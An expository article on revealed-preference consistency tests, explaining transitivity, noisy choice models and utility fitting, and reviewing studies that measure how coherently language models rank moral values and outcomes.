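# Revealed-Preference Consistency Tests as a Measure of Agent Coherence

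## What it means for choices to follow one ordering

A revealed-preference consistency test checks whether an agent's choices could all have come from one ordering of the options. Economists devised the first such tests for shoppers, and researchers now run them on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and assistants. An *agent* is anything that makes choices, here usually a language model under a particular prompt. *Coherence* is how well one ordering can represent an agent's choices. An observer can describe what an agent prefers, and predict its next choice from that description, only if the agent is coherent.

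Suppose someone offers a language model three tasks, two at a time. Between fixing a bug (A) and translating a letter (B), it picks the bug. Between translating the letter and sorting a list (C), it picks the letter. Between sorting the list and fixing the bug, it picks the list. Now try to give each task a score so that the higher score always wins. A has to score above B, and B above C, so A scores above C. But the model picked C over A. The scores would have to satisfy

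$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

which makes $u(A)$ larger than itself. No three numbers will do it. Three options that an agent chooses in a circle like this form a *cyclic triple*.

An agent's preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a case that Schumm published in 1987, in which an agent compares three boxes that each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because it likes box 1's red ball better and likes their other balls equally. In the same way, it prefers box 2 to box 3 only for the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for the blue ball. This cycle is possible because, for each colour, the agent notices a difference in one comparison and misses it in the other two. For example, it likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2, yet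 finds the one in box 3 exactly as attractive as either.

When offered all three boxes, such an agent can't choose by ranking them, because for each box there is another it prefers. It may also be vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look like an improvement to the agent but together only cost it money.

### Preference relations and utility functions

A *preference relation* on a set of options lists which options the agent holds to be at least as good as which others. Write $x \succcurlyeq y$ for "x is at least as good as y". The agent strictly prefers x to y, written $x \succ y$, when $x \succcurlyeq y$ holds and $y \succcurlyeq x$ does not. It is indifferent, written $x \sim y$, when both hold. Two properties matter most:

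- *Completeness*: for any x and y, either $x \succcurlyeq y$ or $y \succcurlyeq x$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $x \succcurlyeq y$ and $y \succcurlyeq z$, then $x \succcurlyeq z$.

Completeness is easy to overlook because the usual question format guarantees it. A *forced choice* question accepts only A or B, so it records a preference for every pair, including pairs on which the agent has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" on a set of moral dilemmas. "Equal" means indifference, while "Depends" is closer to incompleteness, because the agent declines to rank the pair. The researchers excluded both answers from their rankings and reported separately how often models gave them, so the rankings cover only the comparisons on which a model took a side.

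A *utility function* $u$ gives each option a number such that $u(x) \ge u(y)$ exactly when $x \succcurlyeq y$. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent a preference relation if and only if the relation is complete and transitive.

One direction is immediate, because the order of numbers is complete (of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other) and transitive. Any relation that copies this order is therefore also complete and transitive.

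For the other direction, we can define $u(x)$ as the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. If $x \succcurlyeq y$, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so $u(x) \geq u(y)$. If $x \succcurlyeq y$ fails, then $y \succ x$ by completeness, and by the same argument y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count does not, so $u(y) > u(x)$. Therefore $u$ ranks the options exactly as the agent does.

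If the agent prefers A to both B and C and is indifferent between those two, the counts for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 2. For the model with the three tasks, each task is at least as good as itself and one other, so every count is 2, a three-way tie that contradicts all three of the model's choices.

(Infinite sets need an extra condition. Rank the points of a plane by their first coordinate and break ties by the second: the ranking is complete and transitive, and no utility function represents it. Tests on language models use finite lists, so this rarely matters in practice.)

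The numbers from the counting argument represent only the order of the agent's preferences, so replacing 3, 2, 1 with 1000, 2, 1 represents the same preferences. This is *ordinal* utility, where any transformation that keeps the order is as good as the original. On a *cardinal* utility scale, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, so one can say the agent prefers A to B by more than it prefers B to C. Plain choices between sure options cannot establish such a scale. That requires richer data, such as choices between gambles, which Frank Ramsey used in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944. The frequencies with which an agent picks one option over another can also provide such a scale, under further assumptions about why its choices vary.

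### From pleasure to purchases

In *The Road to Rationalization*, the economist D. Wade Hands traces the theory of consumer choice from the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger treated utility as a cardinal measure of inner pleasure and pain. Vilfredo Pareto later argued that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that social scientists should keep to comparisons of better and worse. By the 1930s, ordinal rankings were replacing quantities of pleasure in the theory.

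Paul Samuelson took the objection further in a 1938 article in *Economica*. Ordinal theory still relied on introspection to establish how a person trades one good off against another. He argued that if economists cannot know utility by introspection, many will doubt that they can know these trade-offs that way either. He proposed to start again from what people buy, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

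The method infers preferences from purchases, without asking people what they prefer. Suppose a shopper spends £10 on one basket of goods when she could have bought a different basket for £9. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that by choosing one basket while another was available, a consumer reveals a preference for it. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom, is that she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases, which rules out cycles of any length. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, is a slightly relaxed version that suits a finite record of purchases.

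Historians disagree about how far Samuelson wanted to rid economics of mental states. The familiar account describes him as a behaviourist who meant to do so, but Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, calls that account misleading and argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Most economists continued to think of preferences as mental. The tests work on either view, because passing one means that a ranking fits the agent's choices and leaves open whether anything inside the agent resembles a ranking. This is convenient for language models, where that question is even harder to answer.

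### Sampled answers and fresh contexts

A shopper makes each purchase once. A language model can face the same question a thousand times, and its answers may differ. As Buchanan and Foster explain in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), these models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The network gives each candidate token a score, its *logit*, and the software then usually draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, then

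$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}},$$

where $T$, the *temperature*, is a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, a gap of 1 between the logits yields "A" about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0.1 yields it about 52 or 53 times, which is close to a coin flip. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model answers "A" every time in both cases, and the near-tie looks like a firm conviction.

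An experimenter who asks each question once at temperature 1 will record some "preferences" that would reverse if the question were asked again. Buchanan and Foster avoid sampling by reading the gap between the logits directly, but this limits them to single-token answers, which they describe as fast and associative, without deliberation. When a model reasons at length before it answers, the reasoning is sampled, so the gap at the final token depends on what the model happened to write. A common alternative is a *random utility model*, in which the agent chooses the option with the higher utility at that moment, and the utilities vary from one choice to the next. Under this model, an occasional reversal is not enough to show incoherence.

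Experimenters can also put every question in a fresh context, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. Nobody can do this with a human subject, who remembers the last question, gets tired and may try to look consistent. One study in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) ran 400 independent sessions on two models, 100 for each condition in each model. When a model's answers agree across fresh contexts, the agreement has to come from the model, the prompt and the wording of the questions, including the order of the options. A model that always picks whichever task comes first will produce a perfect cycle if the experimenter lists the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, which is one reason careful experimenters shuffle the order.

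### Stated preference, revealed preference and downstream behaviour

An agent that drafts reports for a laboratory may rank accuracy above speed when someone asks in the abstract what it values. That ranking is its *stated preference*. When a researcher has it choose between many pairs of specific assignments, it may mostly pick the quick and rough one. The ranking the researcher infers from those choices is its *revealed preference*. Whether it checks the figures when given an ordinary report to write, with no mention of preferences, is its *downstream behaviour*. The three can disagree, and how often they do is an empirical question.

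Researchers disagree about which preferences to call "stated" and which to call "revealed". Gu, Wang and Han, in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), call the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts stated, and its decisions in detailed scenarios revealed. They asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave them a scenario in which they controlled a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), argue that such a decision is not revealed, because the trolley is hypothetical and the model faces no consequences from its choice. They count a choice as revealed only if the model then has to do the task it picked. They therefore also classify as stated the choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected in 2025, in which a model reads two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and picks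 one. Under the definitions above, a ranking inferred from those choices is revealed.

Wang and colleagues have a point, since people also choose differently when nothing is at stake. But their stricter standard depends largely on the assumption that a tedious task is a burden to a language model, and it is unclear whether that is true. It is safest to ignore the label and look at what the model had to do.

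Even a model that carries out the task it chose has been asked what it prefers, so downstream behaviour needs a separate test. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that earlier work typically told models to act in particular ways, which leaves it unclear whether a model was acting on a preference or following an instruction. The gap between preferences and behaviour can be wide. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utility functions to the pairwise choices of seven models, and the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But they found no reliable effect when they used the preferred outcomes to try to get better work out of the models.

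### Objectives in numbers and objectives in prose

A language model's preferences depend heavily on its prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg et al., 2026) suggests that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted. Designers can supply an objective in two different forms.

A *structured motivation* is an objective stated explicitly as numerical weights, a cost function or a ranked list of values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models cost functions for medical diagnosis. For example, a prompt might set the cost of a false alarm at 1, a missed illness at 5 and a deferral to someone else at 0.5. If the model puts the probability of illness at $p$, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of $1-p$, ruling it out costs $5p$, and deferring costs 0.5. The policy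 with the lowest expected cost is to rule illness out when $p$ is below 0.1, diagnose it when $p$ is above 0.5, and defer in between.

A *prose motivation* describes a motive or personality in ordinary sentences, such as "You are a careful doctor who hates to miss a sick patient but does not like to frighten people." It describes the same general preferences as the cost function but doesn't fix either threshold, because many different cost functions would fit that description.

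The two prompts differ in how well an observer can check *adherence*, the degree to which an agent's choices match the objective someone gave it. An observer who has the cost function and the model's probabilities can score adherence case by case, but under the careful-doctor prompt the observer can catch only gross departures. Coherence can be tested under both prompts, because the test compares the agent's choices only with one another.

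### What coherence leaves out

An agent can be coherent whether or not its ordering is a good one. If every choice a perfectly coherent agent made were reversed, the resulting agent would have the opposite preferences and would pass all the same transitivity tests. An agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet is also perfectly coherent.

An agent can consistently follow an ordering other than the one its designer intended or its instructions set out. Yamin and colleagues found that the diagnostic decisions of the models they tested were substantially but not perfectly consistent. Yet all of the models struggled to adopt a cost function given in the prompt, and to describe the one that best explained their decisions.

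The ordering may also not last. Answers from fresh contexts describe one model under one prompt, and they give no direct evidence about the same model late in a long conversation or in a different kind of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from dedicated questions and then examined how the models played strategic games. Without persona instructions, the models' play suggested less concern for others and for the environment than their answers did, and they favoured their own payoff more strongly than the fitted preferences predicted.

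## Transitivity tests when choices are noisy

The most direct way to test whether an agent has a single preference ordering is to offer it every pair from a list of options and count the cycles in its answers. The result is hard to interpret because an agent that has an ordering will still produce cycles if it sometimes makes mistakes. Averaging the answers can also make an agent look orderly when it has no such ordering.

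### Counting cyclic triples

Suppose an agent sees each pair of $n$ options once and must pick one option from it. Any three options then form either a ranking, in which exactly one option beats the other two, or a circle, in which each option beats one and loses to one.

This lets an experimenter count the circles from each option's number of wins, $w$, without inspecting any triples. There are $\binom{w}{2} = w(w-1)/2$ ways to pick two of the options it beat, so it comes top of that many ranked triples. Subtract the ranked triples from all the triples, and only the cyclic ones remain:

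$$\text{cyclic triples} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

Five options with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins form 10 triples. The option with four wins beats both others in 6 triples, each option with two wins does so in 1, and the option with no wins does so in none. That makes 9 ranked triples, so the remaining one is cyclic. It must contain the three middle options, since the top option beats everything and the bottom option loses to everything. A perfect ordering would give 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and therefore $6 + 3 + 1 = 10$ ranked triples.

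Longer cycles need no separate count. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, look at the choice between A and C. If A won, then A, C and D form a circle. If C won, then A, B and C do. Any longer cycle shrinks to a triple in the same way, so an agent with no cyclic triples has a complete ranking. (This can fail if the experimenter skips some pairs.)

The baseline for a transitivity score is an agent that flips a coin for every pair. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of the agent's triples will be cyclic. A model whose triples are 75% transitive is therefore doing no better than chance. If the score instead measures whether all the choices in a set fit a single ranking, the baseline falls quickly as the set grows. Coin flips produce a complete ranking of four options 37.5% of the time, of five options about 12%, and of seven options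 0.24%. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) scored language models on sampled subsets of items and found that measured transitivity tends to fall as the subsets get larger. Scores for different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from having an ordering. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine options numbered 0 to 101 and an agent that prefers the larger number in every pair but one. If the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if it prefers 0 to 101, there are 100, one for each number in between. In both cases, changing one choice would give the agent an ordering.

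### How noise makes cycles

Now suppose an agent ranks x above y and y above z, but on any pair it picks the wrong option with probability $e$, independently of the other pairs. There are two ways for it to produce a circle. It can slip only on the choice between x and z, which has probability $e(1-e)^2$. Or it can slip on both of the other choices and get that one right, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. Together:

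$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

If an agent has a transitive preference ordering but chooses against it 10% of the time, on average 9% of triples will be cyclic. Seven options make 35 triples, so an experimenter who asks about each pair once should expect about three cycles from this agent.

Repeating each question reduces the effect of noise. If an agent answers against its preference 10% of the time, and the experimenter asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong for fewer than 1% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of triples will be cyclic.

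Slips are rarely equally likely on every pair, and repeating each choice and taking the majority answer does little for near-ties. An agent that picks the worse option 45% of the time will still get the majority of five wrong about 41% of the time. If all three pairs in a triple are that close, the chance of a cycle falls only from about 25% to about 24%. Repetition doesn't help at temperature zero, where the same prompt should return the same answer every time. It also doesn't remove a bias such as favouring whichever option comes first, because the bias is present in every repeat.

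### Two definitions of a noisy ordering

A better approach is to work with choice probabilities. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that the agent picks a over b. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is the condition that, for any three options,

$$\text{if } P(a,b) \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(b,c) \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P(a,c) \ge \tfrac12.$$

The agent's majority choices must be transitive. This condition suits an agent that has one fixed preference ordering but sometimes fails to follow it.

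In a random utility model, by contrast, the ordering itself changes: the agent may rank the options abc at one moment and cab at another. Whenever such an agent fails to rank a above c, it must also be failing to rank a above b or failing to rank b above c. So the probability of the first failure is at most the sum of the other two:

$$1 - P(a,c) \le [1 - P(a,b)] + [1 - P(b,c)].$$

Rearranged, this is the *triangle condition*:

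$$P(a,b) + P(b,c) - P(a,c) \le 1.$$

Regenwetter and colleagues give an example of an agent that meets the triangle condition but violates weak stochastic transitivity. A university teacher lets her student offer her two of three meeting places, and she always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. From closest to farthest, the places are abc on Mondays, bca on Wednesdays and cab on Fridays. Over many weeks she picks a over b two thirds of the time and b over c two thirds of the time, but a over c only one third of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, so she violates weak stochastic transitivity. But $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = 1$, which is the most the triangle condition allows. She should pass, since she follows a sensible ranking each day.

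Suppose an agent has $P(a,b) = 0.9$, $P(b,c) = 0.9$ and $P(a,c) = 0.6$. Its majority choices follow the order a, b, c, so it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But it violates the triangle condition, because $0.9 + 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$, which is greater than 1. If the agent made each choice from a ranking drawn from some fixed mixture, it would pick a over c at least 80% of the time, not 60%.

Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle condition do not imply each other. An agent that violates only weak stochastic transitivity may want different things at different times, while one that violates only the triangle condition may have a single preference ordering but make errors at very uneven rates. With up to five options, a random utility model fits the choice probabilities if every triple satisfies the triangle condition. With six or more, the model imposes further conditions, and researchers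 have to check directly whether some mixture of rankings fits.

### Cycles in human choices

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles. He made five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of \$4.00, and showed the chances as sectors of a disc so that neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart by probability. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by payoff and between distant gambles by the chance of winning. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed to choose this way, and offered them each pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One student later described the rule Tversky had expected, and said he did not think it could lead to cycles but was not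 sure.

According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of the transitivity violations was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people. Twelve fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

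People may still have cyclic preferences in some cases. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used a mathematical paradox to build sets of lotteries in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. They found that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after considering the possibility that preferences are transitive and choices are noisy. Human choices seem to be mostly transitive, but experimenters can find exceptions if they look for them.

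### Moral choices in five language models

Researchers testing language models can avoid much of the statistical trouble because they can often read choice probabilities directly from the model's output distribution. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with choice experiments designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and all the violations were in the Chat and Instruct versions, which developers train further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

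*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. It used seven moral principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into basic kinds. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each was represented by one-sentence descriptions of someone violating it, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). A model read two descriptions and answered "1" or "2" to indicate which violation was morally worse.

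Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues arranged the vignettes in six blocks, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each of five models, or 60 sets in all. They tested every set against three models of choice:

- The *weak utility model* is weak stochastic transitivity under another name.
- The *high-certainty model* requires the agent to follow a single order with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.
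- The *random utility model* requires some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles to reproduce the probabilities.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
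| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of all seven principles in about one set in 400, so 36 passes out of 60 (60%) are evidence of a lot of structure in the choices. But a model that ranked these violations by how bad they are should pass every time, and sampling noise can't explain the failures, because the researchers read the probabilities directly. The weak utility model also treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99, which is how DeepSeek could pass it nine times without once meeting the high-certainty standard.

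Some of the failures don't look random. GPT-5.2 failed the weak utility model in only two sets, and DeepSeek in three. Both of GPT-5.2's failures and two of DeepSeek's came from the same three vignettes, in both presentation orders: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. There are 35 triples in a set, so two models from different companies are unlikely to have failed on the same one by chance. This may be a stable cycle of the kind Tversky was looking for.

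The effect of presentation order is more troubling. The same vignettes appeared in both orders for each of the five models and six blocks, giving 30 cases. Reversing the order changed whether the choices satisfied the weak utility model in 8 cases, and changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26. The second figure overstates the effect because it includes trivial changes. In the first block, for example, GPT-5.2 only swapped sanctity and authority, which were next to each other near the bottom of its ranking.

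Other rankings almost completely reversed. In the fifth block, Gemini ranked physical care worst and loyalty least bad in one order, and loyalty worst and physical care least bad in the other. The two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs, so on those pairs Gemini picked the same position both times, regardless of which vignette was there. Llama 4 did the same on 20 of 21 pairs in its fifth block. Yet all four of these sets of choices satisfied the weak utility model.

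Choices that depend heavily on position can still be transitive. If an experimenter lists the seven principles and, in every pair, shows the one higher on the list first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a perfect ranking. In the previous section, the same habit produced a perfect cycle under a different layout. A model with a position habit can therefore pass or fail a transitivity test that uses only one layout, depending on how the experimenter arranged the pairs.

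### What averaging can hide

Researchers often average a model's answers over different items and presentation orders before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The other four also agreed closely on the ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average satisfied the random utility model even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

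For example, suppose the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which break the triangle condition, come from a model that responds only to position, and responds more strongly for some pairs than for others. If the experimenter swaps the options in each pair, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which break the condition in the opposite direction. The average of the two sets is 0.5 for every pair, which easily satisfies the condition, so the averaged choices could have come from a mixture of rankings even though neither set could.

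Averaging can create agreement with the random utility model but can never destroy it, because if two sets of probabilities each come from a mixture of rankings, their average comes from a larger mixture of rankings. The 107 human data sets also pooled people's choices, so their good results are weaker evidence about any one person than they may seem. But averaging can produce violations of weak stochastic transitivity, as it did when the teacher's three daily rankings, each perfectly transitive, were averaged into a cycle.

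Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact and report that they match none of the individual sets. Their block-by-block results support this for DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

"Artefact" may also be too strong a word. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel out a position habit, and what remains should reflect the content of the vignettes. Four models from four companies would be unlikely to arrive at nearly the same ranking if no effect of content remained. One explanation is that the models picked up on severity, since human raters had judged the physical-care vignette worse than the loyalty vignette in every block. The average could then be decent evidence of which vignettes a model tends to treat as worse, but a poor predictor of its answer when it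 is shown two of them in a particular order.

An important limit of the study is that all five models ran with reasoning switched off, because the method relies on the probability of the first token, before any deliberation. Many models now reason before they answer, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would add structure.

### Models that reason before they answer

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on four axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity and two conditions on choices between gambles. To test transitivity, they asked a model about all three pairs in each triple of options and measured the share of triples without a violation. The options in one triple were to tell a lie that saves a person's life, to tell the truth, which results in a person's death, and to stay silent, with the same result.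 Models could also answer "Indifferent".

Models that generated reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more consistently, across several model families and sizes. Prompting the models to act out an emotion, or injecting one into their internal activations, lowered the scores modestly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes a penalty for choices that no objective could rationalize, reports that violations were widespread and that extra reasoning substantially reduced them.

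These results don't settle the question about moral choices. Many of the items in *Sparks of Rationality* involve sums of money, and Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximize expected gains even without being told to. A model that calculates each option's expected value can rank the options by that number, so its choices will be transitive as long as its arithmetic is right. There is no such number for comparing an insult with a disloyal remark. The scoring is also generous, since a model that answered "Indifferent" to everything would count as perfectly transitive.

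The final answer does not always follow from the reasoning, either. In one transcript, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving \$20 and \$30. It reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the \$30. Tak and colleagues also ran the models at the equivalent of temperature zero, so each prompt produced one fixed answer, which does not show how close the decision was.

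### A ladder of outcomes against a fixed alternative

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models with reasoning on and off, using outcomes whose order is hard to dispute. They turned each outcome used by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. The middle rung of one ladder is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On the bottom rung, the person feels only a faint flicker of contentment, and on the top rung, a happiness more intense than any they have felt before.

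Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human validators flagged the ones that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the rungs were in a clear order. Of 146 ladders, 100 were kept. When the researchers asked the models to compare two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the higher rung 97.3% of the time on average.

The main test compared every rung of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, using 20 trials per comparison, half in each presentation order. A coherent model should pick a better rung at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. Ajayi and colleagues counted a ladder-alternative pair as *monotonic* if the ladder's share of wins never fell from one rung to the next better one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of pairs were monotonic, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

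The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show one of the failures. GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between each rung of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. As the human's happiness increased, the model's preference for it weakened twice, between the third and fourth rungs and between the sixth and seventh.

This test is a close relative of the triangle condition. Let a be a higher rung, b a lower rung and c the fixed alternative. Then the triangle condition becomes

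$$P(b,c) - P(a,c) \le 1 - P(a,b).$$

The left side is the drop in the model's win rate as it moves up the ladder. If the model always prefers the higher rung in a direct comparison, the right side is zero, so no drop is allowed. If it prefers the higher rung 97% of the time, a drop of up to three percentage points is compatible with a mixture of rankings. With 20 trials, the smallest measurable drop is five points, so a single stray answer can make a result fail.

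A failure of this kind need not be a cycle, either. If a model picks the fourth rung over the alligator 90% of the time and the fifth rung over the alligator 85% of the time, its majority choices still fit the ranking "fifth rung, fourth rung, alligator". The results therefore don't show that about 40% of the comparisons contain cyclic preferences. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is strict and also report less strict ones. On average, the best-fitting monotonic curve explained 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77% of the results had a statistically significant upward trend. The rung also helped predict choices that were held out from fitting. The models respond to how good the outcome is, but unevenly.

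The measure can be too lenient as well as too strict. A model that picks the fixed alternative over all seven rungs produces a flat line of zeros, which counts as monotonic. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of significant upward trends, 58%. Some of its lead probably comes from comparisons in which one option won every time. Such choices are perfectly coherent, but they test the model less than closer comparisons would.

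Six models ran with reasoning both off and on. The table gives the share of monotonic results for each.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

As in *Sparks of Rationality*, reasoning usually made models' choices more consistent on this test. It helped five of the six models, though the large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Even the best model with reasoning failed about one time in five. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, which counts against the earlier claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale.

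Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species, 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less consistent on subjects that people disagree about in the training data. That is plausible, but a few awkwardly worded rungs could explain much of the difference, since only four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

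## Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

Counting cycles can show that no single ordering fits an agent's choices, but when an ordering does fit, the count doesn't reveal which one. To find it, and to predict choices the agent has not yet made, researchers fit a utility function. They search for one number per option so that the numbers reproduce the observed choices as closely as possible, and then check those numbers against choices they had set aside. Several recent studies of language models borrow their procedure from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. It has six steps:

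1. Write a list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short texts, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.
2. Choose which pairs to ask about. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection, fitted rough utilities, and then asked mainly about pairs whose utilities were close and whose outcomes had come up least. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 comparisons for a list of the same length. With a shorter list an experimenter can ask about everything, as Autenrieth (2026) did in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, with 144 scenarios and all 10,296 pairs.
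3. Ask about each pair in both orders, several times. Mazeika and colleagues put each prompt to the model ten times at temperature 1 and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer.
4. Turn the answers into a choice probability. If a model picks the kayak 9 times out of 10 when it comes first and 5 times out of 10 when it comes second, the estimate is 14 out of 20, or 0.7.
5. Fit the utilities, usually with a Bradley-Terry or a Thurstonian model.
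6. Test the fit on pairs that played no part in it. The share of these choices that the utilities predict correctly is the *held-out accuracy*.

### Bradley-Terry utilities and Elo scores

The *Bradley-Terry model* turns a gap between two utilities into a choice probability:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(x)} + e^{u(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

A language model sampling between two answers at temperature 1 uses the same formula, with logits in place of utilities. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility leaves them unchanged.

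Suppose options a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The gap is 1 between a and b and between b and c, so the agent picks a over b with probability 0.73, and b over c with the same probability. The gap between a and c is 2, so the agent picks a over c with probability 0.88. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for each of the first two choices and about 7.4 to 1 for the third, which is the product of the first two odds.

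The Bradley-Terry model therefore requires much more than transitivity. The agent from the previous section chooses a over b with probability 0.9, b over c with probability 0.9, and a over c with probability 0.6. Its majority choices are transitive, but no Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce these probabilities. Under the model, odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c multiply to 81 to 1 for a over c, which is a probability of almost 0.99.

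The usual way to find the best-fitting utilities is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the numbers that make the observed choices most probable. For this agent, they are about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The resulting predictions are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, each wrong by about 0.22.

*Elo scores*, familiar from chess and from chatbot leaderboards, are Bradley-Terry utilities in different units. The formula is

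$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_x - R_y)/400}},$$

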